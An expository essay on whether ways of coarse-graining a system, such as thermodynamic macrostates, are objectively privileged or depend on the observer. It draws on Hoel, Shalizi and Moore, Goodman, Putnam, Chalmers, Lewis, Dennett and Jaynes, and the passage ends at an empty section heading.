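# Are some coarse-grainings objectively privileged, or does the choice of abstraction depend on the observer?

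## What is a coarse-graining, and what would make one privileged?

A coarse-graining is a rule for describing a system in less detail by treating many of its exact states as one. Temperature and health both work this way. Two people whose bodies differ in every cell can both count as healthy. People state most of their goals in such terms, including those they give to AI systems, but the world does not come labelled with them. Some groupings may belong to the system itself, so that anyone who studied it carefully enough would have to find them, or they may depend on what the person describing the system can see, can do and wants to know.

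### States and groupings

The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), is a gas in a box. A microstate of the gas is a complete description at the finest level under consideration. It gives three position coordinates and three momentum coordinates for each molecule, or 6n numbers for n molecules. A macrostate is a set of microstates that a higher-level description treats as one state, such as all the arrangements of molecules with a given volume, pressure and temperature. If two molecules of the same kind trade positions and momenta, the microstate changes and the macrostate stays the same. But the macrostate cannot change, for instance to one with a higher pressure, unless some molecule's position or momentum changes. Philosophers call this one-way dependence supervenience. It holds for every way of grouping microstates,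 so it cannot show that one grouping is better than another.

A coarse-graining assigns every microstate to exactly one macrostate, so the macrostates form a partition of the microstates. Every measurement produces a coarse-graining. *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics* (2025) gives the example of a ruler that has lost some of its marks. Some lengths that gave different readings on the full ruler now give the same reading, so they fall into one group. Any real instrument likewise groups together states that a more precise instrument would separate.

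One partition is finer than another if it splits the other's groups further. The density of a gas at each place in the box gives a finer partition than the total amount of gas does. Two partitions can also be incomparable, as when one person sorts a crowd by age and another by blood type. Two sets of variables that look different can give the same partition. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, for an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume sort the microstates into the same groups as temperature and entropy do. So a dispute about privilege should be about partitions, because two scientists who use different variables may not disagree about anything.

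### An eight-state chain

A gas has too many microstates to work through by hand. A much smaller system comes from Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, a paper on causation at different levels of description. It has eight states and moves in steps. From any of states 1 to 7 it goes to one of states 1 to 7, each with probability 1/7, so it sometimes stays where it is. From state 8 it always returns to state 8. A transition matrix gives, for each state now, the probability of each state at the next step. Here the full matrix has 64 entries, but seven of its rows are identical and it shrinks to this:

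| State now | Probability of each of states 1–7 next | Probability of state 8 next |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 1–7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

The eight states in the table can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, of which 127 have two groups and 1,701 have four. Most people who look at the table will want to put states 1 to 7 in one group and leave state 8 on its own, which gives a chain with two macrostates, each of which leads to itself with certainty. The number of partitions, called a Bell number, grows very fast with the number of states. Three states allow only five partitions (all separate, all together, and three ways of pairing two and leaving one out), and four states allow 15. Ten states allow 115,975 and twenty allow about 51.7 trillion, according to *Bell or exponential numbers* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) arranges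 the partitions of a system in a lattice, with the microscopic description at the bottom and the single all-inclusive group at the top. Many paths lead from one to the other, and neighbours on the same row may have nothing in common except their number of groups.

Suppose someone splits the chain down the middle instead, into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each state in the first group stays in the group with probability 4/7 and leaves it with probability 3/7, so these are also the probabilities for the group as a whole. In the second group, states 5, 6 and 7 move to the first group with probability 4/7, but state 8 never does. To give the whole group a single probability, someone has to decide how much weight each state gets. Equal weights give 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7, but other weights would give a different number, and the eight-state matrix doesn't determine which weights to use. This problem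 doesn't arise with {1–7} and {8}, because all the states within each group have the same probability of moving to the other group.

### Interventions and information

Theories of causation usually fix such weights by imagining an experiment in which an intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. The notation do(X = x), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, distinguishes this from merely observing that X has the value x. For example, low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so a person who sees a low reading should expect rain, but a person who pushes the needle down should not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change that can affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. An intervention need not involve a human. *Emergence and Causality in Complex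 Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) places intervention on the second of Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge, above correlation and below claims about what would have happened otherwise.

In the eight-state chain, do(state = 3) puts the system in state 3 whatever state it was in before. Interventions like this let an investigator learn things that watching alone may not reveal. For example, someone who only watches a chain that began in state 2 will never see state 8, because no path leads there from state 2.

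An intervention distribution gives the assumed probability of each possible intervention. Hoel sets each of the eight states with probability 1/8. When he groups the states into {1–7} and {8}, he sets each group with probability 1/2, where setting a group means averaging over its microstates. State 8 is then set with probability 1/2, and each of the other seven states with probability 1/14. So moving to the coarser description also changes the intervention distribution over the microstates, which Hoel acknowledges and builds on.

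The measures used here are entropy and mutual information, both from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the values that X can take. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely states has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where the last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is the same in both directions. Tosses of two unrelated coins share 0 bits. If all positions are equally likely, a light switch shares 1 bit with its bulb, and in Hoel's example a dial with 256 positions, each giving a different brightness, shares 8 bits with its lamp.

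If the present state is equally likely to be any of the eight, then so is the next one, and its entropy is 3 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty if it is one of states 1 to 7, which have seven equally likely successors, and none if it is state 8. The average is 2.46 bits, so the present state provides about 0.54 bits of information about the next (Hoel gives 0.55). Hoel uses the term effective information for this mutual information between present and next state under uniform interventions. The grouping {1–7}, {8} has 1 bit of effective information, and Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. The split down the middle has about 0.015 bits.

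### Privileged, observer-relative or arbitrary

With these tools it is possible to separate three positions that people often run together.

- (a) The system alone fixes the right grouping. Such a grouping is privileged: facts about the system single it out, with no input from an observer's senses, abilities or goals.
- (b) The system fixes the grouping only after someone has supplied a parameter, such as what the observer can measure or which question is at issue. Such a grouping is observer-relative, but once the parameter is in place the rest is a matter of fact.
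- (c) Any grouping is as good as any other, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

An observer-relative coarse-graining is not thereby arbitrary, though the two ideas are easily confused. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) argues that thermodynamic properties are not merely human, because a thermometer should give the same reading for a system prepared in the same way, whoever holds it, and fresh coffee is in an objectively different state from coffee that has stood for half an hour in a cold room. This seems right as an argument against arbitrariness, but it doesn't establish privilege, since somebody first had to take an interest in the difference between hot and cold coffee and build an instrument that responds to it. We would expect thermometer users to agree on the observer-relative view too.

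An argument by Jansma and Hoel has a similar gap. They reject relativism, by which they mean the view that no level of causation is privileged, on the ground that some levels plainly capture a system's workings better than others. That is a good objection to someone who thinks all groupings are equal. But a relativist who thinks the best grouping depends on the question can agree that some levels are better and ask what they are better for. Jansma and Hoel also reject reductionism, the view that only the microscopic level causes anything. Reductionism also treats one level as privileged, the finest partition of the system.

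Shalizi and Moore give the clearest statement of the observer-relative position, writing that "Nature has no preferred questions." An investigator begins with variables that are measurable and of interest, and these define an initial partition of the microstates. If past readings help to predict future ones in a way that the present reading does not capture, the investigator refines the partition. The process ends when the present macrostate contains all the information from the past that would improve the prediction. For given starting variables, there is a unique coarsest partition of this kind, and it does not depend on anyone's preferences. Different starting variables generally lead to a different partition.

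Suppose an observer of the eight-state chain can see only whether the number of the present state is odd or even. One odd reading rules out state 8 for good, and from then on each reading is odd with probability 4/7, whatever came before. A long run of even readings suggests that the chain is in state 8, although no single reading can show this. For predicting further readings, then, the only useful thing to know is whether the chain is in {1–7} or in {8}. An observer who can see only whether the number is above 4, or only whether it is 3, arrives at the same distinction, as does anyone who can see any difference among the eight states. Because such different observers all arrive at this grouping, it is about as close to privileged as an observer-relative grouping can be.

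The toy example is an unusually favorable case, though, and even here the agreement covers only prediction. A person who wins a pound whenever the chain lands on an odd number cares about the difference between states 1 and 2, even though that difference has no effect on the dynamics. A grouping that is good for prediction can therefore merge states that matter differently to someone's goals. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use high-level variables to define an alignment target, which is what an AI system is meant to pursue or respect.

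### Which parameters, and how many winners

The obvious candidates for the missing parameter are what a person can observe, what they can do and what they want to know. Turning the choice of grouping into a solvable problem adds to this list. In *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014) take four inputs as given: the microscopic process, the observable of interest, a measure of predictive accuracy, and a weighting for each future moment. They then solve for the compressed states and their dynamics, the map from microstates to those states, and the rule that turns a compressed state into a prediction, balancing accuracy against the amount of measurement and computation required. Only the first of the four inputs, the microscopic process, describes the system. A scientist studying a flock of birds, for example, may want to predict its centre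 of mass but not the position of each bird. Changing the observable, or the accuracy measure for the same observable, can change the best compression.

The time between measurements can also serve as a parameter. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of gas with a fixed temperature and number of molecules, whose pressure and internal energy someone measures once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that one year's readings don't help predict the next year's, so a macrostate has nothing left to predict at that interval.

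Which coarse-graining comes out best also depends on which ones are allowed. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) distinguishes all possible coarse-grainings from the much smaller set that a physical description allows. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, build the same restriction into a general definition, on which a coarse-graining counts as emergent only relative to a class of admissible groupings and an attribute that is supposed to improve. They grant that searching for the grouping that improves the attribute most removes some of the dependence on the observer, but it does so only for that attribute and under those constraints, and the best grouping need not be unique. None of these parameters has to come from a mind. Hoel notes that a system's natural surroundings may act on it with statistical regularities, much as an experimenter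 would. But the surroundings are not part of the system, so a grouping that depends on them is not privileged in the strict sense.

Anyone who claims that some groupings are privileged also has to say how many. Hoel's 2016 paper looks for the single level at which effective information peaks, and proposes that neuroscientists find it in the brain by measuring ever larger groups of neurons. Jansma and Hoel look for a few levels. In one of their examples, a system of five states can be partitioned in 52 ways, and five of those partitions make a causal contribution of their own. A more modest claim would be that the system determines a ranking of its groupings, with no sharp line between the privileged ones and the rest.

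The distinction affects which objections apply. Shalizi and Moore argue that if macrostates were purely objective, scientists would have to use one level of description, whereas thermodynamics, with its totals for a whole system, and hydrodynamics, with its local densities, both pass their tests for many of the same systems. This is a serious problem for the view that one level is privileged, but not for the view that several are, or that levels can be ranked and both theories rank high. A ranking, however, needs a single standard. Liu and Zhang compare two ways of reducing a polygon with 81 vertices to one with nine. One reduction improves both of their symmetry measures, while the other improves one measure and worsens the other. We can't say whether the second reduction is better or worse than leaving the polygon alone until we decide how to weigh the two kinds of symmetry against each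 other.

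## Why not say that every grouping is as good as every other?

There are serious arguments for position (c), the view that the choice between groupings is arbitrary, though hardly anyone believes this about gases or health. The arguments show that absurd groupings also pass tests that seem to favour sensible ones, such as whether a grouping puts similar things together.

### The ugly duckling

Suppose that a good grouping puts similar things together, and that things are more similar the more properties they share. In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the "theorem of the ugly duckling", which implies that no grouping is better than any other by this test. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the argument and looks for a way to avoid its conclusion.

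If we count predicates that are true of the same birds as one predicate, there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates for two swans, a cygnet and a duckling, because each predicate is either true or false of each bird. The two swans share four of these, since a predicate that is true of both can be true or false of the cygnet and true or false of the duckling (2 × 2 = 4). A swan and the duckling also share four, since a predicate that is true of both can be true or false of each of the other two birds, and the same reasoning applies to every pair. Each pair also has four predicates that are true only of one bird, four that are true only of the other and four that are true of neither. If we measure resemblance by dividing the number of shared predicates by the number that are true of at least one of the two birds, every pair scores 4/12, or 1/3.

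With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. The eight-state chain has 256 predicates, and any two states share 64 of them. States 1 and 2, which behave identically, share no more predicates than states 1 and 8 do.

Most of these predicates seem like gimmicks, such as "is the first swan or the duckling", but it's hard to say what is wrong with them without already having a list of good predicates. The word "or" isn't the problem, since "is Czechoslovakian" contains no "or" but, as Blumson points out, amounts to "is Czech or is Slovakian". Recognising fewer properties doesn't automatically help either. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted no negative or disjunctive properties, and Blumson argues that this leaves each thing with at most one property, so that no two different things resemble each other. Blumson prefers to keep counting shared properties but to weight them by how natural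 or important they are.

The weights then determine which objects belong together. The cygnet belongs with the duckling if size and colour count most, but with the swans if parentage does. The theorem shows that we need a weighting, not that all weightings are equally good. Its proof uses only the fact that the objects are distinct, and a system with dynamics has more structure than that. In the eight-state chain, comparing states by their rows in the transition matrix gives a reason to group 1 with 2 and not with 8, though someone still has to decide to compare rows.

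### Grue emeralds

Past predictive success isn't enough to show which groupings we should prefer. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" in 1955 to show why. *Conceptual spaces* (Scholz and Vosgerau, 2025) quotes his definition, on which things examined before a time t are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue. Let t be next New Year's Day. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. If this record justifies the prediction that emeralds first examined next year will be green, it seems to justify equally well the prediction that they will be grue, which means blue.

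Logic alone gives no reason to prefer sorting things by colour to sorting them by whether they are grue. Many people find "grue" suspicious because its definition mentions a date, but whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Take four kinds of thing: green and examined early, green and not examined early, blue and examined early, and blue and not examined early. There are exactly three ways to split them into two pairs: by colour, by date, and by whether they are grue. Any two of these partitions can be used to define the third. People who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and they would complain that our word mentions a date. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

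The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors tries to use geometry to distinguish natural properties from others. He proposes that a natural property occupies a convex region, in which everything between two members is also a member. In a space whose dimensions are colour and time, green forms such a region, but grue splits in two at t. This result depends on the choice of dimensions, and Gärdenfors himself raises the worry that people could pick a space in which their favourite properties count as natural. He answers that our spaces have adapted to the world through our successes and failures in dealing with it. Scholz and Vosgerau object that his criteria describe an economical mind but don't show that the world has the same divisions. Their objection is a problem for someone defending privileged groupings, but someone who thinks that groupings are observer-relative can accept both the objection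 and Gärdenfors's proposal.

### A rock that runs every program

Grue concerns how we sort things. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we have the same freedom in describing how a system behaves over time. He was arguing against the theory that to have a mind is to run the right program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument and replies to it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A physical system implements the automaton if we can match its physical states to the machine's states so that they change as the rule specifies.

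1. A rock is never in exactly the same microstate twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of microstates that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
3. Choose an automaton. Putnam's example alternates between two states, so over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
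4. Put s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ together in a macrostate a, and put s₂, s₄ and s₆ together in a macrostate b. Match a with A and b with B.
5. The rock now goes through abababa, just as the automaton requires. A different grouping would match it to any other automaton that takes no input.

If this is right, the rock runs every such program, including any that would be sufficient for a mind. So someone who can choose macrostates freely can find any orderly behaviour in almost anything, and unrestricted maps can likewise fit any algorithm to any neural network.

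Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only one run of the machine. To implement the rule "A leads to B", a system must be one that would go to b if it were in a, however it got there. Putnam built his macrostates from what happened between 12:00 and 12:07. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a microstate that belongs to neither a nor b. An automaton may also have states that it doesn't visit on a given run, and Putnam's construction matches nothing to them. Chalmers doesn't object that a and b are unnatural jumbles of microstates, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support that objection.

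Chalmers then shows that this is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock (any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states) and a dial (any part that stays in whichever of many positions it is set to). We can match the clock's sequence with the dial at position 1 to one run of the automaton. We can then match the sequence with the dial at position 2 to a run from a state that the first run missed, and so on until every state is covered. This grouping satisfies every "if it were" condition, for any automaton without inputs.

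Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine is given a dial and a memory of its inputs, it implements the second by the same definition.

Chalmers requires the physical system to have the right internal structure. He divides each state of the automaton into components, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the system and respond correctly to every combination of the others. A Putnam-style grouping can then succeed only if each region stores a record of all the regions at the previous step. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, which rules out rocks. The requirement doesn't rule out imaginary systems of unlimited size, and Chalmers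 concedes that he needs a further condition to exclude them, perhaps that a uniform causal mechanism must lie behind each transition. He doesn't define "uniform", and the condition seems to reintroduce the distinction between natural and unnatural states.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, denies that unrealised possibilities matter and defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. Even if this is enough for a mind, it is not enough for a useful coarse-graining. To predict whether the rock will be in a or b at 12:05, we would have to predict its microstate and then look it up in a list that nobody could compile until the seven minutes were over.

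Chalmers accepts that computational descriptions are observer-relative in a weak sense. Most systems implement several automata, so our purposes affect which description we use, but whether a given description fits the system is objective. This answers position (c) but does not rule out position (b).

### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the distinction Chalmers could not find exists in the world itself. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. He writes that such properties carve reality at the joints "and everywhere else as well". But he thinks a small minority of them are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. Mass is a plausible example and grue is not. Naturalness comes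 in degrees, so being metallic can be fairly natural if metals share a set of closely related, more basic features. If Lewis is right, the weighting that Watanabe's theorem shows we need is part of the world.

Critics usually complain that philosophers posit natural properties rather than find them. Lewis allows that someone might take the difference between natural and unnatural classes as a basic fact, without further analysis. Scholz and Vosgerau describe the kinds that metaphysicians study as "primitives that are postulated" to solve problems about laws and causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, any claim that a particular property is perfectly natural is a bold hypothesis, and we shouldn't expect a list of such properties before physicists have a final theory.

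We can still justify positing natural properties by the problems they solve. Lewis holds that the laws of nature are the axioms of the system that best combines simplicity with information about the world. How simple a system is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. If any vocabulary were allowed, someone could define a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the whole of true physics holds. "Everything is F" would then be very simple and very informative, and it would be the only law. Lewis prevents this by allowing only predicates that refer to natural properties.

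But it may be possible to prevent this with fewer assumptions. Scholz and Vosgerau discuss philosophers who start with the basic predicates of whichever science is at issue and let the world determine how good a system those predicates can produce. This makes laws relative to a vocabulary, and so moves from position (a) to position (b). *No Work For a Theory of Universals* goes further and proposes revising Lewis's other accounts so that they don't need perfectly natural properties either. Each revision that succeeds weakens the case for positing such properties.

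Natural properties would in any case help only a little with coarse-graining. If physics is the guide, the perfectly natural ones belong to the finest level. Temperature and health can be natural only to a lesser degree, and we would need a rule for measuring that degree. One obvious rule is that a property is more natural the shorter its definition in more basic terms.

### Patterns that save space

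The philosopher Daniel Dennett also uses length of description, but he needs no list of natural properties. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit map, which records every data point separately, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is six frames of 900 dots each. A program produced them by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones and so on, to make five black bars, and then adding different amounts of random noise. A bit map of a frame takes 900 bits, one for the colour of each dot. A shorter description may be "black and white bars, except for the following dots". Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so nine exceptions add only about 90 bits. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that this method saves nothing.

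The last clause can change the result. If a quarter of the dots are exceptions, a list of all 225 exceptions takes more than 2,000 bits, much more than the bit map. A better code, which uses the fact that most dots are not exceptions, needs only about 730. The bars therefore pass the test, although someone who knew only how to make lists would conclude that they fail.

Putnam's grouping of the rock's microstates does badly on this test. The string abababa is short, but we can't recover anything about the rock from it without a list of which microstates belong to a and which to b. That list is about as long as a full record of the rock.

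Dennett doesn't think that his test picks out a single best pattern. In one example, Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors. Brown has found further structure in what Jones regards as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do much harder calculations. Both get rich. Two interpretations of the same person's beliefs can likewise predict well over the long run and still disagree about important cases, and no deeper fact decides between them. In such cases, Dennett writes, the choice of pattern would be "up to the observer". His patterns are as objective as the profits people make by using them, but the same data can contain more than one.

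McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thinks this doesn't go nearly far enough. We can write any dataset as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, attribute a bulge in sea level of about twenty kilometres at the equator to the Earth's rotation, a difference of some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka to uneven gravity, and a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal to more local causes such as tides and currents. McAllister argues that no test free of human preferences separates these patterns from the infinitely many others. Predictive success doesn't, because a pattern that predicts badly is still present in the new data, only with more noise. Nor does compression, because a change in the noise can change which pattern compresses the data best. He concludes that all patterns are equally real, since the world causes the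 whole dataset and must therefore cause every component of it.

That last step seems wrong. Suppose we produce a string of numbers by tossing coins, subtract it from the sea levels, and call what is left the remainder. The string and the remainder add up to the data, but the oceans had nothing to do with the string. We can detect this by compression, because describing the string and the remainder separately takes more space than describing the sea levels alone. McAllister is right that how well a pattern compresses depends on the whole dataset, but this matters little here because the question is which groupings suit a given system.

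### The choice of language

A more awkward problem for compression is that the length of a description depends on the language. Dennett considers someone who describes each frame by giving it a name. He replies that a general system needs a name for every possible frame, so the names will be as long as the bit maps. This is true if all the names have the same length. But a code could use the single digit 0 for the noisiest of the six frames, and a 1 followed by the bit map for every other frame. This code covers every possible frame, and it describes a frame of random noise in one bit. Because there are few short descriptions, fewer than one frame in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than its bit map in any given language. But which frames those are depends on the language.

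A standard theorem limits the damage. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the data x in a programming language U. If U and V can both express every computation, there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

An interpreter for V written in U, followed by the shortest program in V that outputs x, is a program in U that outputs x. It is longer than the V program only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so c can be the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on the data. If one pattern's total description is shorter than another's by more than 2c bits in one language, it is also shorter in the other.

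The choice of language matters less as the amount of data grows. A language with one particular frame built in saves about 900 bits on that frame, which is the full length of the data if they consist of 900 dots but a negligible fraction if they consist of a billion. With enough data, a pattern that saves even one bit per hundred dots will outweigh any such fixed advantage. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, describes Dennett's patterns as regularities that exist in virtue of mathematical facts about compressibility. When the dataset and the savings are both large, these facts hardly depend on the language.

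The constant also matters when two patterns fit the data equally well, because more data of the same kind will never separate them. Until New Year's Day, every emerald we examine will fit the green and grue hypotheses equally well. The green hypothesis is shorter in our language, and the grue hypothesis is shorter in the other language. Compression therefore reduces Goodman's problem to the choice of a starting language without solving it, and only new evidence can correct a bad choice.

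### Patterns at a scale

James Ladyman, Don Ross and David Wallace have developed Dennett's idea into a form of realism in which what exists is relative to scale. To an engineer, an iron bar is a continuous solid. At the scale of its atoms it is a lattice that is mostly gaps, and at a high enough temperature there is no bar at all. These descriptions don't compete, because they describe patterns at different scales of length or energy. Scale is also much less personal than Jones's taste for easy calculations, since physicists can specify a length or an energy without mentioning anyone's interests.

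McAllister quotes the definition that Ladyman and Ross gave in 2007. A real pattern must support predictions about unobserved cases. It must also carry information about at least one pattern in an encoding with less logical depth than a bit map. (Logical depth is roughly the amount of computation needed to get from a short description to the data.) Finally, no physically possible device could predict that same pattern from another real pattern of lower logical depth. McAllister objects that the definition presupposes current physics and allows only one real pattern per dataset. The first objection is fair if the aim is to justify all knowledge of the world from nothing, but someone who asks about the macrostates of a gas can reasonably assume some physics. The second seems to misread the definition. A pattern needs to predict only one thing that no real pattern of lower logical depth predicts,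 so Jones's and Brown's patterns can both qualify.

*Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst 2020) uses the same definition to make sense of Hoel's causal emergence. Dewhurst takes this emergence to be causal but also epistemic, meaning that it concerns what we can know.

A scale still doesn't determine a grouping. We can sort people by age or by blood type at the same scale, and both groupings support predictions. Scale-relative realism therefore fits best with the view that a system has many good groupings, and that we need both a scale and a question to choose among them.

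So position (c)'s conclusion fails, although its premise holds. Without a restriction on groupings, any two birds are as similar as any other two and a rock runs every program, so anyone who thinks some groupings are better has to accept a restriction. Chalmers bases his on separate regions of space, Lewis on a feature he posits in the world, and Ladyman, Ross and Wallace on a scale, while the compression reply requires a language. Whether any grouping is privileged then depends on whether the restriction can come from the system itself or has to come from someone who studies it.

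## Are the macrostates of a gas facts about the gas or about the observer?

Physicists group the microstates of a gas by pressure, volume, temperature and a few other quantities, not by anything like grue. They have disagreed since the 1870s, when James Clerk Maxwell raised the question, about whether these groups belong to the gas or reflect what people can measure and control. The disagreement is sharpest over entropy, which by definition depends on the grouping.

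### Entropy as a count

Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the entropy of a macrostate is

S = k ln W,

where W is the number of microstates in the macrostate and k is a constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (Positions and momenta vary continuously, so for a real gas W is a volume in the space of microstates.) A microstate has no entropy of its own. It has the entropy of the macrostate it falls into, and a different partition can give it a different one.

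Suppose a box holds two red and two blue molecules, each of which can be in the left or right half, so there are 16 microstates. At first, both red molecules are on the left and both blue ones are on the right. A colour-blind observer who counts the molecules on each side finds two and two, which fits six microstates, and so assigns an entropy of k ln 6. An observer who counts each colour separately finds two red on the left and two blue on the right, which fits only one microstate, and so assigns an entropy of k ln 1 = 0. The molecules then move until there is one of each colour on each side. The colour-blind observer still counts two and two, so the entropy they assign hasn't changed. For the other observer it has risen to k ln 4, since either red molecule and either blue one could be on the left.

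The physicist E. T. Jaynes concludes in *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992) that two experimenters can assign different entropies to a gas in the same microstate without either making a mistake. The total energy of the molecules, by contrast, does not depend on how anyone groups their states.

Entropy can increase only if microstates are grouped into coarser macrostates. In the finest partition, every microstate is its own macrostate, so W is always 1 and the entropy is always zero, even when a gas expands or coffee cools. John von Neumann made a similar point in 1932, remarking that for an observer "who knows all coordinates and momenta, the entropy is constant" (quoted in Buscemi 2025). *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) narrows the choice by counting an entropy as thermodynamic only if its grouping corresponds to thermodynamic observables. Several groupings meet that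 condition. The paper uses three, including one that follows the energy in each region, for studying how energy spreads, and one that follows the energy of the whole system, for systems driven from outside.

### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes turns the point about colours into a thought experiment in which argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2. They are identical except that A2 can pass through "whifnium", an undiscovered element, and A1 can't. He starts with one mole of A1 in the left half of a box and one mole of A2 in the right half, both at 300 K and the same pressure, then removes the wall between them. The gases mix, while the temperature and pressure stay the same.

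Each gas now has twice the volume. A mole contains N = 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, and each of the 2N molecules has twice as many places to be, so W grows by a factor of 2²ᴺ. The entropy rises by

ΔS = k ln 2²ᴺ = 2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 joules per kelvin,

where R = Nk ≈ 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin is the gas constant. A physicist who has never heard of the two kinds calculates a rise of zero, because argon has mixed with argon and every quantity in the calculation is what it was before. This physicist will never make a wrong prediction as long as nobody has any whifnium.

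With whifnium, the difference between the two answers can be measured as work. If a whifnium piston replaces the wall, A2 passes through it and presses equally on both sides, but A1 can't pass through, so it pushes the piston as it expands. If A1 expands slowly, drawing heat from the surroundings to stay at 300 K, it does RT ln 2 ≈ 1.73 kJ of work. A second piston, made of a material that lets A1 through and blocks A2, yields another 1.73 kJ. The total is about 3.5 kJ, which equals T ΔS and is enough to lift a 70-kilogram person five metres. Someone who has neither material gets no work from the same two gases, even if they know that there are two kinds of argon.

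To the physicist who knows of only one kind of argon, the experiment with the pistons appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics. The argon seems to end as it began, but 3.5 kJ of heat has left the surroundings and turned entirely into work, so the entropy of the surroundings has fallen by 11.5 joules per kelvin with no apparent increase elsewhere. For the physicist who knows of both kinds, the entropy of the argon rose by the same amount and no law has been broken. Jaynes adds that a third physicist, who knows that A2 is itself a mixture, could produce the same apparent violation for the second physicist. He concludes that the second law forbids only reproducible decreases in entropy that someone brings about by manipulating the variables used to define the entropy, so an apparent violation is a sign that somebody has overlooked a variable.

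Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, had already called entropy "anthropomorphic". His example is a crystal of Rochelle salt. Its entropy is a function of temperature and pressure in one set of experiments, and of temperature, strain and electric polarisation in another. The crystal's entropy is undefined until someone specifies its state variables.

### Belief or control?

Calling entropy "anthropomorphic" suggests that it depends on what people believe, and Jaynes does describe it as a measure of ignorance. Shalizi and Moore object that, on this view, an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it.

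Shalizi, in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, argues more formally against equating entropy with an observer's uncertainty. If the entropy of an isolated gas were an ideal observer's uncertainty about its microstate, it would stay constant between measurements, because the laws of mechanics are reversible and never turn two different microstates into the same one. Each measurement would then reduce it on average, provided that the observer updated by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The entropy would therefore tend to fall as the observer watched the gas, whereas real entropy rises. Jaynes avoids this result by recalculating the probabilities from the latest measurement alone. Shalizi objects that someone who treats probabilities as rational beliefs has no good reason to throw away the earlier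 evidence. He would rather define entropy by the volume of microstates compatible with the present macrostate.

Jaynes could accept this with little change to his view. The argon calculation doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, only on which variables someone can manipulate, and Jaynes also describes W as a measure of how much control an experimenter has over the microstate. Wallace (2023) develops this idea of control in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*. He characterises an agent by the operations it can perform, and uses a coarse-graining to remove the details that make no difference to those operations. Learning more about a gas lowers its entropy only if the agent can act on the information. The partition still varies between agents, but it depends on their equipment, so a machine with the right two membranes would collect the 3.5 kJ even though it has no beliefs.

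### Relative and objective

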